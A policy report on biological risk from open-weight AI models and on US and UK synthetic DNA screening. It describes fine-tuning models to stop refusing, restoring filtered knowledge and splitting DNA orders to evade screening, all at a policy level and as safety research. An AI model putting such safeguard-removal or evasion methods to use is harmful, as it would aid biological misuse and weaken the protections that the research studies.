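In the Action Plan's passage on open models, the White House kept NTIA's support for openness but left out the thresholds and the possibility of restrictions. It gave NTIA the new job of helping to persuade small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. Some of the monitoring continued for another purpose. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. NTIA had wanted this kind of figure as an early warning, but CAISI published it mainly as news about competition in AI.

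### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, within weeks of the plan. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could before release. Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by checking how often the model refused unsafe requests. The refusal rate is a poor guide to the harm an open model could do, because users can train the model not to refuse.

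OpenAI's researchers therefore trained a private copy to stop refusing and to score as high as possible on tests related to biological weapons. They did the same for cyber-attacks. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a budget of millions of dollars, who could alter such a model but not build one from scratch. They did not release the altered copies.

They compared the biological version with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse requests. SecureBio helped run further tests.

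| Test | Compared with | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | o3 | One point higher |
| Tacit knowledge | Kimi K2 | About the same |
| OpenAI's other biological tests | o3 | Lower |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | Human experts | Lower |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Slightly higher |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | The Chinese open models | Significantly higher |
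| SecureBio's tests, on average | o3 | Similar |
| SecureBio's tests, on average | DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | About 3 to 5 points higher |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability of open models but "does not substantially advance the frontier". This conclusion helped persuade OpenAI to release gpt-oss.

The comparison may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to existing capabilities, because the researchers did not give the Chinese models the same dangerous training. Those models could probably have done better with it, which would make OpenAI's addition even smaller. However, the tests may have understated what gpt-oss can do. The researchers had limited training data and simple software tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the tests also used harmless questions as a stand-in for work on weapons.

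The choice of o3 as a benchmark is harder to defend. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, but as a precaution it was about to treat GPT-5, which had much the same biological ability, as High. OpenAI therefore put its strongest safeguards around a closed model while releasing an open one that, at its worst, had roughly comparable biological ability, even though it could not add safeguards to the open model afterwards.

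The standard of adding "little more than existing open models" also rises as new models are released. If each new open model scores three points above the previous best, every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after ten releases the best score has risen by thirty points. An American company that judges itself this way also lets its least cautious competitor decide what is acceptable, since any model that a Chinese developer publishes becomes part of the baseline. Wallace and colleagues recognized the problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. NTIA had warned a year earlier that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to distribute another. OpenAI's researchers expected that if progress continued, even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold.

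### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

If users can undo a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous material out of its training data. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biological content and roughly halving the text from several other biological sources. The halving had no clear effect on gpt-oss, which did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount.

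O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a much stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open models. They trained several language models from scratch, identical except for their data. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about one document in twelve. A milder version sent some of those documents to a second program, which kept the harmless ones.

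The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general ability.

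More importantly, the filtered models resisted the researchers' attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of further training, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles also quickly disabled those safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. Businesses often retrain open models for innocent purposes and could remove an added safeguard without meaning to.

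Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, conceding that 10,000 steps of further training is not very much and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. They place more hope in good training material being hard to find. The questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. If so, the filter would stop many casual users but do less against an organized group that included a biologist.

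Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. A second type of safeguard, which disrupts a model's handling of dangerous text, helped, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. They note that a person who can find the right document could read it without a model. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can explain the document to a novice or combine it with others.

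The models in the study were small and not competitive even with others of their size, and the tests covered factual knowledge, not practical work. A stronger model might work out some of what the filter removed. Troubleshooting knowledge is particularly hard to filter because it draws on ordinary laboratory biology that most developers would want to keep.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a possible improvement. They filtered the data and also suppressed the unwanted knowledge while building the model. Restoring that knowledge then took more than 20 times as much further training text as with filtering alone. They used medical literature in place of dangerous biology and a model with only a billion parameters, so they have not yet shown that the method works on the systems that worry governments.

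### Viral data and biological design tools

Filtering is especially important for biological design tools, because a protein model does not converse with users and so cannot refuse a request. Developers also usually publish these tools with open weights. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, from its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

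In ESM3-open, the filtering made predictions about mutations in viral proteins much worse, with little effect on other proteins. Researchers knew less about how easily users could undo such filtering, or how model size affects the protection. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's October study with SecureBio and Oxford researchers, investigated both questions using ESM-2, an older family of protein models. The researchers trained versions of several sizes on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, while performance on other proteins barely changed. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size, which is encouraging because developers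 are likely to build larger models.

The protection was uneven, however. Much of the loss in performance came from a single family of viruses, and for several others the effect on predicting mutations was small or uncertain. The protection was also easy to reverse, because further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models took more resources to restore, but the amount was modest even for the largest. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "moderately effective" but not durable. An earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), had reached a similar conclusion about Evo 2.

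These results weaken the hope that scarce data will prevent misuse of open models. Assembling a dangerous set of documents for a chatbot may take money and expertise, but biologists openly share the sequences of many viruses, for good reasons. Filtering also makes a model worse at predicting how viral proteins will change, and so less useful to people designing vaccines to stop an outbreak.

### How far open models trail in 2026

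In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. In August 2026 CNN's *Open vs. closed* reported that experts believed open models were "mere months behind", which is consistent with CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gap may vary by subject. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, unsettled investors who had counted on a lasting American lead, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that it was still far behind Western models on cybersecurity tests.

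None of these estimates is specific to biology. OpenAI first treated a product as having High biological capability in July 2025. If the lag in biology were also about eight months, open models would have reached a similar level by about March 2026. But nobody can monitor a model running on a user's own computer the way OpenAI monitors its own product.

There is little public evidence on whether open models have reached that level. OpenAI's paper gives an unusually full account of an American release, but it describes a model from 2025. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had mentioned filtering harmful training data, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. Useful results on Chinese models have come from American testers, and include OpenAI's comparisons and CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2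 answered sensitive biology questions more readily than American models did. These results do not show what the Chinese developers checked before release.

### An exemption from review

The voluntary review of advanced models that Trump ordered in June 2026 gave his administration a chance to examine open models more closely. On 4 August officials described the framework to AI companies at a closed meeting. They said Chinese open-weight models would not be tested, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that American open models were also exempt, though officials might review them later if their abilities improved sharply. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

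The exemption made little immediate difference to biosecurity, because the review covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, regardless of their biological capabilities. There is also a reasonable argument for testing closed models first. They are generally ahead, so their results give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. The White House had made a similar argument about foreign systems in the Action Plan.

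But a test of another developer's closed model cannot show whether an open model's developer has filtered its training data well, or how much capability an attacker could restore. Testing before release is also more valuable for an open model, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. The American review nevertheless exempts open models.

Officials have since sent mixed signals about openness. The Decoder relays a New York Times report that the White House favoured bans on particular Chinese open models over a blanket ban, on grounds of national security. The list of 15 technologies critical to national security that the White House published in August does not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). A ban could discourage American companies from building products on a Chinese model, but it would do little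 to stop someone planning an attack from using a copy downloaded earlier or obtained abroad.

### Openness or limits

Supporters of open models have a strong case on research and competition. Outsiders can examine an open model without the developer's permission. *Deep Ignorance* depended on openly available data and methods, and its models are now public too. NTIA also argued that open models spread power beyond a few large companies and let hospitals, for example, use AI without handing over patients' data. Some of the benefits exist because nobody can withdraw the model. When the American government suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost it within hours, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. This may be why Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) described the American move towards open models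 as a possible opportunity for countries such as the United Kingdom.

The argument about China is also partly about security. If American developers stopped releasing open models, people who wanted one would use a Chinese model instead, so an attacker would lose very little. The United States would give up influence over how such models work without removing the danger. This argument is persuasive as long as Chinese models are about as capable as the American ones that would be held back, but it would not justify releasing an American model well ahead of every Chinese one in biology.

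Supporters also say that open models help defenders. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said that they have a "tremendous role", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that they strengthen security. Most of the examples come from computer security, where a company can use an open model to find a flaw in its software and fix it within days. Biological defence is slower, because a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. Open models help the scientists who design vaccines, but they may not help defenders as quickly as they might help an attacker.

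The main argument for limits is that officials can later lift a restriction on a harmless model, despite some harm to researchers and businesses, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous one. Laboratory evidence weakens this precautionary argument. Active Site's trial found no significant benefit for novices even though they used leading closed models without safety classifiers, so an open model of the same ability would probably not have helped them much more. Better models may change that result, and skilled users may already gain more than novices do, but a government that restricted open models today would be acting on a forecast of harm.

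Limits on open-weight models could stop short of a ban. NTIA described releasing a model in stages, or giving the weights only to vetted researchers. A developer could also publish a filtered version and keep the full one for approved users, though the research on protein models suggests that this would deter careless users better than determined ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Companies on both sides have money at stake. Cheap Chinese models put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI to lower their prices, and many of the technology companies that signed an open letter against regulating open weights have a business interest in them. OpenAI signed the letter but, according to the New York Times report, privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese models.

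A fixed threshold for open release would avoid the main defect of OpenAI's test. A developer would have to show that its model stayed below a set level of biological ability even after a serious attempt to make it dangerous, regardless of what other companies had published. American law could impose this on American developers but not on Chinese ones, so the safety benefit would shrink as Chinese models improved.

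The other response is to protect the materials that an attacker needs, whatever model they use. NTIA (2024) suggested in a fact sheet that access to "material components" could be restricted if open models raised biological concerns, and in the Action Plan the White House relied on the screening of synthetic DNA orders. This approach lets a government promote open models and still guard against their misuse, if the screening exists. Officials told companies on 4 August 2026 that open models would be exempt from review, a year and a day after Trump's deadline for new screening rules.

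## US screening of synthetic DNA orders, from the 2024 framework to the November 2026 policy

A government that exempts open-weight models from review has to rely more on controlling the materials an attacker would need. For synthetic DNA, the main American control was a framework that Biden's officials wrote in 2024. In May 2025 Trump ordered it revised or replaced within 90 days, but the White House didn't issue the new policy, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), until 5 November 2026. NSTM-6 adds federal testing and much heavier penalties, but it applies to roughly the same buyers as the 2024 framework.

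### The 2024 Framework

Suppliers began screening orders well before the government imposed any screening requirement. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the practice to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that an attacker could also use the technology. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily. Epstein and colleagues describe later measures by government and industry as a series of reactive steps.

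In 2023 the federal health department recommended voluntary baseline standards for the industry (HHS, 2023). *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), summarizes them. Under the standards, suppliers should verify that anyone who receives a sequence of concern is a legitimate user, and everyone involved should keep records of the transfer. Makers of benchtop synthesizers should also verify their customers and identify sequences of concern before the machine makes them.

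OSTP used it as the technical basis for the 2024 Framework, which required recipients of federal life-science grants to buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from companies that followed it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's online guide, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, listed the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy among the funders concerned, and gave the starting date as 26 April 2025. Northwestern University's *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* gave it as 26 October 2024. OSTP revised the Framework in September 2024, which probably explains the difference.

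A company qualified by making a declaration, for which the CDC, the federal public health agency, had an optional template. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is only a few sentences long. In it, the company "self-attests to complying" and promises to update the statement if anything changes. The Johns Hopkins center kept a list of companies that had made such declarations, so a university could check whether its supplier was on it. The list relied on the companies' own claims, and nobody had tested whether their screening worked.

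The Framework was more specific about what suppliers should look for. Until October 2026, it defined a sequence of concern as one whose closest match belonged to an organism or toxin on the government's list of dangerous agents or, for international orders, on its export control list. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the definition excluded any sequence identical to one in an unregulated organism or toxin. Dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so without this exception suppliers would have stopped many legitimate orders. Suppliers could choose their own screening software but were to apply NIST's standards where these existed.

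### From 200 nucleotides to 50

Suppliers had to compare every stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order with the sequences of concern. OSTP planned to shorten this screening window to 50 nucleotides on 13 October 2026.

The software moves the window along the order one nucleotide at a time. If the order is L nucleotides long and the window is W nucleotides long, the last full window starts at position L − W + 1, so there are L − W + 1 windows to check. An order shorter than the window has no full windows to check.

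| Length of order | Windows of 200 nucleotides | Windows of 50 nucleotides |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 801 | 951 |
| 200 | 1 | 151 |
| 150 | 0 | 101 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 |

Shortening the window from 200 to 50 nucleotides adds 150 comparisons for a 1,000-nucleotide order, an increase of less than a fifth. The change matters much more for short orders. A supplier that applied only the 200-nucleotide rule would have had nothing to check in a 150-nucleotide order, while the 50-nucleotide rule covers all of it. However, a shorter stretch is more likely to resemble a harmless sequence, so suppliers would probably have more false alarms to investigate.

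OSTP also planned to change the definition of a sequence of concern on the same day. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, describes this as a shift "from resemblance to function". Suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even those that resemble nothing on a government list. In 2023, HHS had encouraged the industry to move in this direction as knowledge and software improved.

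A definition based on whether a gene contributes to disease describes the danger better than a list of regulated organisms, especially once AI can design sequences that do not closely resemble natural ones. It is also much harder to apply. A supplier can check a list, but biologists do not know what every gene does, and two experts may disagree about whether a gene contributes to disease. Suppliers therefore needed official guidance on which genes to count. On 2 October 2026, eleven days before the change, Ram wrote that the government had still not published the guidance it had promised.

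### The Framework's status after May 2025

The purchasing condition had been due to start nine days before Trump signed Executive Order 14292, whose screening clause set the 90-day deadline. In a comment that June, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), EBRC, a consortium of engineering biology researchers, gave advice on assessing suppliers' screening and asked for regular updates to the standards.

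Accounts differ on whether the Framework still applied while officials wrote its replacement. ChinaTalk wrote in September 2026 that the administration had "nixed" it. Northwestern's page still presented it as a requirement in July 2026. Ram also treated it as in force, writing that suppliers "must" begin screening for function on 13 October.

The official notice supports Northwestern's reading better than ChinaTalk's. ASPR wrote that agencies "will revise or replace" the Framework, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative dates the replacement to November 2026. Both statements imply that the Framework still existed while it awaited replacement.

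But the Framework's legal basis had been weak since January 2025, when Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for it. The condition could bind researchers only through the terms of their grants, so a laboratory's obligations depended on its funder. The Johns Hopkins guide said only that researchers would "likely" have to check their suppliers. Ram's "must" is too strong for the suppliers, which had no direct duty to follow the Framework. A company that ignored the October change would not have broken a law, though it could no longer have truthfully claimed to comply and might have lost federally funded customers.

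The Framework therefore seems to have remained formally in place until 5 November 2026, but with much less practical effect than its wording suggested. Companies that already screened had their own reasons to continue, while others had little reason to buy new software or train staff for rules the government had said it would change. If the stricter standard did take effect on 13 October, it lasted 23 days before the White House replaced the whole Framework.

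### How NSTM-6 works

Under NSTM-6, recipients of federal life-science funding, and any organizations they pass the money to, may buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". 王 describes this as a change from voluntary self-regulation to a firm requirement. That is accurate for suppliers' claims about their screening, which the government will now verify, but federally funded buyers already had a purchasing requirement under the 2024 Framework, at least on paper.

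When a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a gene, the supplier must verify the customer and screen the order with a system that NIST has tested and approved. These requirements apply to every order of 50 nucleotides or more. If the system flags the sequence, the system reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier investigates and must report any concern it cannot resolve. It keeps its records for at least eight years, which could help investigators trace material long after a sale.

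The Framework had already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. With the screener reporting directly, the authorities no longer depend entirely on a company's willingness to report its own customer. Direct reporting could also produce many reports about legitimate researchers, since people who study dangerous pathogens order sequences of concern as part of their work. NIST is to standardize the deadlines and procedures for reporting, which will need to distinguish routine research from real warnings.

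The two policies use the number 50 differently. In the Framework, it was to be the length of the stretch that suppliers compared with known dangerous sequences. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's account of NSTM-6, it is the length at which an order must be screened. The two rules cover the same orders, but how closely a supplier examines a long order will depend on the screening method. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, so it will also take over the problem of defining dangerous functions.

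The Framework covered sales of benchtop synthesizers, but a manufacturer that checks a buyer once cannot know what the buyer will make years later. NSTM-6 extends control to the use of the machines. A new machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized. Laboratories may use machines offline to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified.

NIST also has to write the standards for screening and for checking customers, and to red-team both screeners and suppliers. These tests could reveal a supplier with good software but careless staff, which a self-declaration would not. They also have to continue after certification, because new AI methods can expose weaknesses that earlier tests missed. AI-redesigned proteins exposed one such weakness, and screening companies released fixes before the study describing it appeared in *Science* in October 2025, according to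 Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

The penalties fall mainly on institutions that receive federal money. They are much the same as those for dangerous research, and include liability under the False Claims Act and a funding ban of up to five years. A university could face these penalties if it assured its funder that it followed the policy while one of its laboratories bought DNA from an uncertified company. Universities will therefore have a strong reason to stop researchers from choosing suppliers on their own. For a supplier, the main consequence of failing to qualify is probably the loss of these customers.

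The White House is phasing in the requirements over 340 days, with the last taking effect on 11 October 2027. That is almost exactly a year after the date OSTP had planned for tightening the old Framework.

| | 2024 Framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Institutions with federal life-science funding | The same, including those that receive the money indirectly |
| How suppliers qualify | Their own declaration | Certification, using a screener that NIST has verified |
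| Length rule | Windows of 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Sequences of concern | Closest matches to listed agents, with function to be added in October 2026 | List and algorithm that NIST maintains |
| Customer checks | Based on HHS advice to verify recipients of sequences of concern | Suppliers must verify customers, to NIST standards |
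| Benchtop synthesizers | Controls on sale | New machines must also refuse unauthorized jobs |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report | Screeners report flagged orders directly, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |
| Records | Based on HHS advice to record transfers of sequences of concern | At least eight years |
| Enforcement | Condition of funding, with no routine testing of suppliers | Federal testing, loss of funding and False Claims Act liability |
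| Timing | Purchasing condition due from April 2025 | Full force in October 2027 |

### Private buyers

The most important criticism of NSTM-6 is that it leaves out private buyers. Most of the people it covers work at universities and research institutes, where employers know who they are and biosafety staff can review their work. A person planning an attack alone would be more likely to buy privately.

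Supporters reply that a company that has installed a verified screener for its university customers may find it simpler to screen every order with it. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist, told *Science* he hoped the policy would have this effect. The White House wrote that agencies should carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". But the Nuclear Threat Initiative found no mechanism in the text for achieving this.

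The reply is also much weaker for suppliers that sell only to private customers, because they gain nothing from certification and screening would cost them money. The White House acknowledged in the policy's preamble that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. A funding condition reduces that disadvantage when the customer has federal money but not in the private market, and an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen orders.

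An American funding rule also does not apply to foreign suppliers that have no federally funded customers, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out. Johns Hopkins suggests that the government could use its purchasing to extend the requirements and align them with international standards, so that a foreign company could meet several countries' rules with one system.

### Split orders

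Esvelt also objected that an attacker could split an order among suppliers. The policy does not require screening of pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides.

Lowering the limit from 200 to 50 makes this harder, because smaller pieces take more laboratory work to assemble. But that work is getting easier. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because new techniques can assemble genomes from short pieces. They want to extend screening to still shorter fragments. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder that strongly supports DNA screening, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

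Screening shorter sequences would require suppliers to check a huge number of harmless orders, because laboratories use very short pieces of DNA for routine tasks such as copying a gene or testing for an infection. Shorter sequences also reveal less about their purpose. Sharing data among suppliers, as the AI Action Plan proposed, would address the problem more directly. Without it, investigators might at least be able to use the eight-year records to reconstruct the purchases afterwards.

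### Existing machines and other routes

NSTM-6 applies to new benchtop synthesizers, but Gronvall pointed out that laboratories already own many machines without the new controls. The White House encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back these machines, but does not require it. A buyback could work for machines near the end of their useful life, but an owner who wanted to avoid screening would have good reason to refuse.

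The problem may shrink without further action as old synthesizers break down or become obsolete, but that could take years, and secondhand sales may move some of them to people the original manufacturer never checked. Monrad and colleagues call securing these machines necessary to their strategy, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full time.

Gronvall also worries that the government has concentrated on synthetic DNA and left other routes open, since scientists can modify an existing organism without ordering its genome from a supplier. This is a good argument against treating screening as a complete defence, but it is less persuasive against the policy itself, because Gronvall considers screening necessary and also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on some of the other routes, including plasmids, live pathogens, automated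 laboratories and contract research companies. A customer who could not buy a dangerous sequence might otherwise pay a contract research company to make it.

### NIST's workload

The whole system depends on NIST verifying screeners for suppliers to use, but NIST's funding for this work is uncertain. If the work runs late, the government will have to postpone the requirements, accept temporary arrangements or leave grantees without enough certified suppliers. Esvelt also expected biosafety officers at research institutions to have much more work.

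However, NIST already had a project on screening standards, described in its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, and Hopkins wrote in August 2026 that its benchmarks for measuring what screening systems can do were maturing. NIST can also test existing commercial and open-source screeners, but it may not be able to keep doing so year after year. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may already have made many current screening protocols inadequate without further fixes. The review that NSTM-6 requires at least every four years would be far too slow for such problems, so NIST would have to update its standards between reviews.

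Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. This last target may conflict with certification, because grantees need to know which suppliers are certified, and a public list would also show which companies are not. Universal screening would largely remove the conflict, since every legal supplier would then be on the list.

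### The open letter and the bills in Congress

Only Congress can impose screening on the whole American market. On 3 June 2026, five months before NSTM-6, AI executives, scientists and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to require it. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the scientists included the Nobel laureate David Baker. The signatories wanted uniform rules for suppliers, as well as records that would let investigators trace an order.

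The letter also covered "the equipment needed to make them", which includes benchtop synthesizers. Neither the letter nor NSTM-6 covers AI developers in the same way. The Congressional Research Service notes that NSTM-6 makes suppliers and their customers responsible for compliance, but not necessarily the developers of AI models or biological design tools. In the same month as the letter, Anthropic published a broader policy framework that would require AI developers to test for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and answer to a government agency.

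Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. NIST would set up a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools and helping policy keep up with the technology. The government would also assess all its existing biosecurity powers, plan how to fill the gaps and begin carrying out the plan within current law.

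The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) explains that the bill would apply to every company selling to American customers and check compliance through audits and adversarial testing. That coverage would close the largest gap in NSTM-6, because the screening requirement would no longer depend on who paid for an order. A separate bipartisan bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, focuses on having NIST develop technical standards.

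The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced later, on 31 August 2026, and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Its official purpose is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". It is probably the House bill that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate one and attributes to Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan.

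The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. Its preferred law would cover suppliers, resellers and manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, and would apply to American companies' sales abroad. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, twice as often as NSTM-6 requires. The law would also let NIST test screeners, including with AI-designed sequences.

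Major American DNA companies support legislation that would require all suppliers to screen orders. They already screen, so a law would impose the same costs on rivals that do not. Their support makes a bill easier to pass, but Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks. Companies could shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by favouring requirements that fit their own software or are too expensive for new competitors. Public technical standards and a choice of independent screeners would reduce that risk. Free screening software would also help, although small suppliers would still need staff to investigate flagged orders.

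Some members of Congress may prefer to see how NSTM-6 works before passing a law. The options presented by the Congressional Research Service include continuing to rely on the executive branch, turning the executive branch's policies into law, and writing a different law. Waiting would give legislators evidence about false alarms, costs and NIST's capacity. However, a trial among federally funded buyers would reveal little about suppliers that serve only private customers, and those suppliers could still skip screening during the trial.

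The letter's signatories had asked Congress to act in its current session. By mid-November 2026 neither main bill had become law, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative was aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if a new law passed quickly and the Commerce Department met a one-year deadline, binding rules for private orders would not arrive until about early 2028.

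## The UK Biological Security Strategy and its DNA screening guidance

In October 2024 the British government asked every supplier and user of synthetic DNA in the country to follow its screening guidance, but did not make screening compulsory. American screening rules, by contrast, are binding but apply only to laboratories that receive federal money. The British guidance came out of a policy on biological threats that is older than the AI Security Institute, and renaming the institute in February 2025 had no obvious effect on it. By August 2026 ministers were considering a screening law, partly because of AI.

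### A policy that began before the AI institute

The UK government's first strategy on biological threats, the *2018 UK Biological Security Strategy* (2018), had the four headings that officials still use: understand, prevent, detect and respond. It did not mention AI, as the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, pointed out when the next version appeared.

The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) reached Parliament on 12 June 2023, five months before Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute. Ministers wrote it with COVID-19 in mind, after the government had spent £321 billion on the pandemic. "Biological security" is broader than biosecurity because it also covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, drug-resistant infections and invasive species. Ministers took deliberate attacks seriously too, and repeated an earlier government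 assessment that a terrorist group would probably carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030.

The strategy has 15 intended outcomes, grouped under four pillars:

- Understand: a "Biothreats Radar" that combines data on outbreaks and other threats for ministers, and regular emergency exercises.
- Prevent: border checks, work against biological weapons, and "responsible innovation", which includes DNA screening.
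- Detect: a national surveillance network, and forensic work to establish where a pathogen came from.
- Respond: tested emergency plans, vaccines and treatments within 100 days, and ways to clean up a contaminated site.

Critics of Britain's response to COVID-19 had complained that nobody knew who was responsible for what, so ministers defined responsibilities unusually precisely. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, leads the strategy and reports to Parliament every year. A senior official oversees delivery, and a Cabinet Office unit coordinates the departments. *Protecting against future pandemics through partnership*, by ADS, the trade body for British aerospace, defence and security companies, puts the spending at £1.5 billion a year. That sum covers every kind of biological threat, so it gives little idea of how much the government spends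 on preventing misuse.

In 2023 ministers presented AI largely as an opportunity. Their main example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which the company released openly after consulting more than 30 experts on the benefits and risks. Ministers also warned that combining AI with robotics and biology created new security risks, but they were more specific about DNA synthesis, which someone could misuse to build a new pathogen. Their response "could include incentivising" the screening of sequences and customers, along with "requirements" for selling or operating benchtop synthesizers. They were apparently more willing then to regulate the machines than the DNA orders.

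### Delivery

The UK government has published two progress reports. *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) covers two years, and *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) covers the year to July 2026.

The government has gone ahead with much of the practical work. Officials released a first version of the Biothreats Radar in May 2025, and a year later 14 departments and agencies were using it. Thousands of people took part in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The government had hoped to extend a project that identifies respiratory infections by genetic sequencing from 10 NHS trusts to as many as 30. The project reached 18 sites, where diagnosis takes an average of seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests.

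Most of the new money is for buildings and natural disease. In the second report, ministers listed £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres, including £580 million for a laboratory at Porton Down, the site of the defence laboratory Dstl. A further £115 million is for defences against threats from AI, including autonomous AI agents as well as biological threats.

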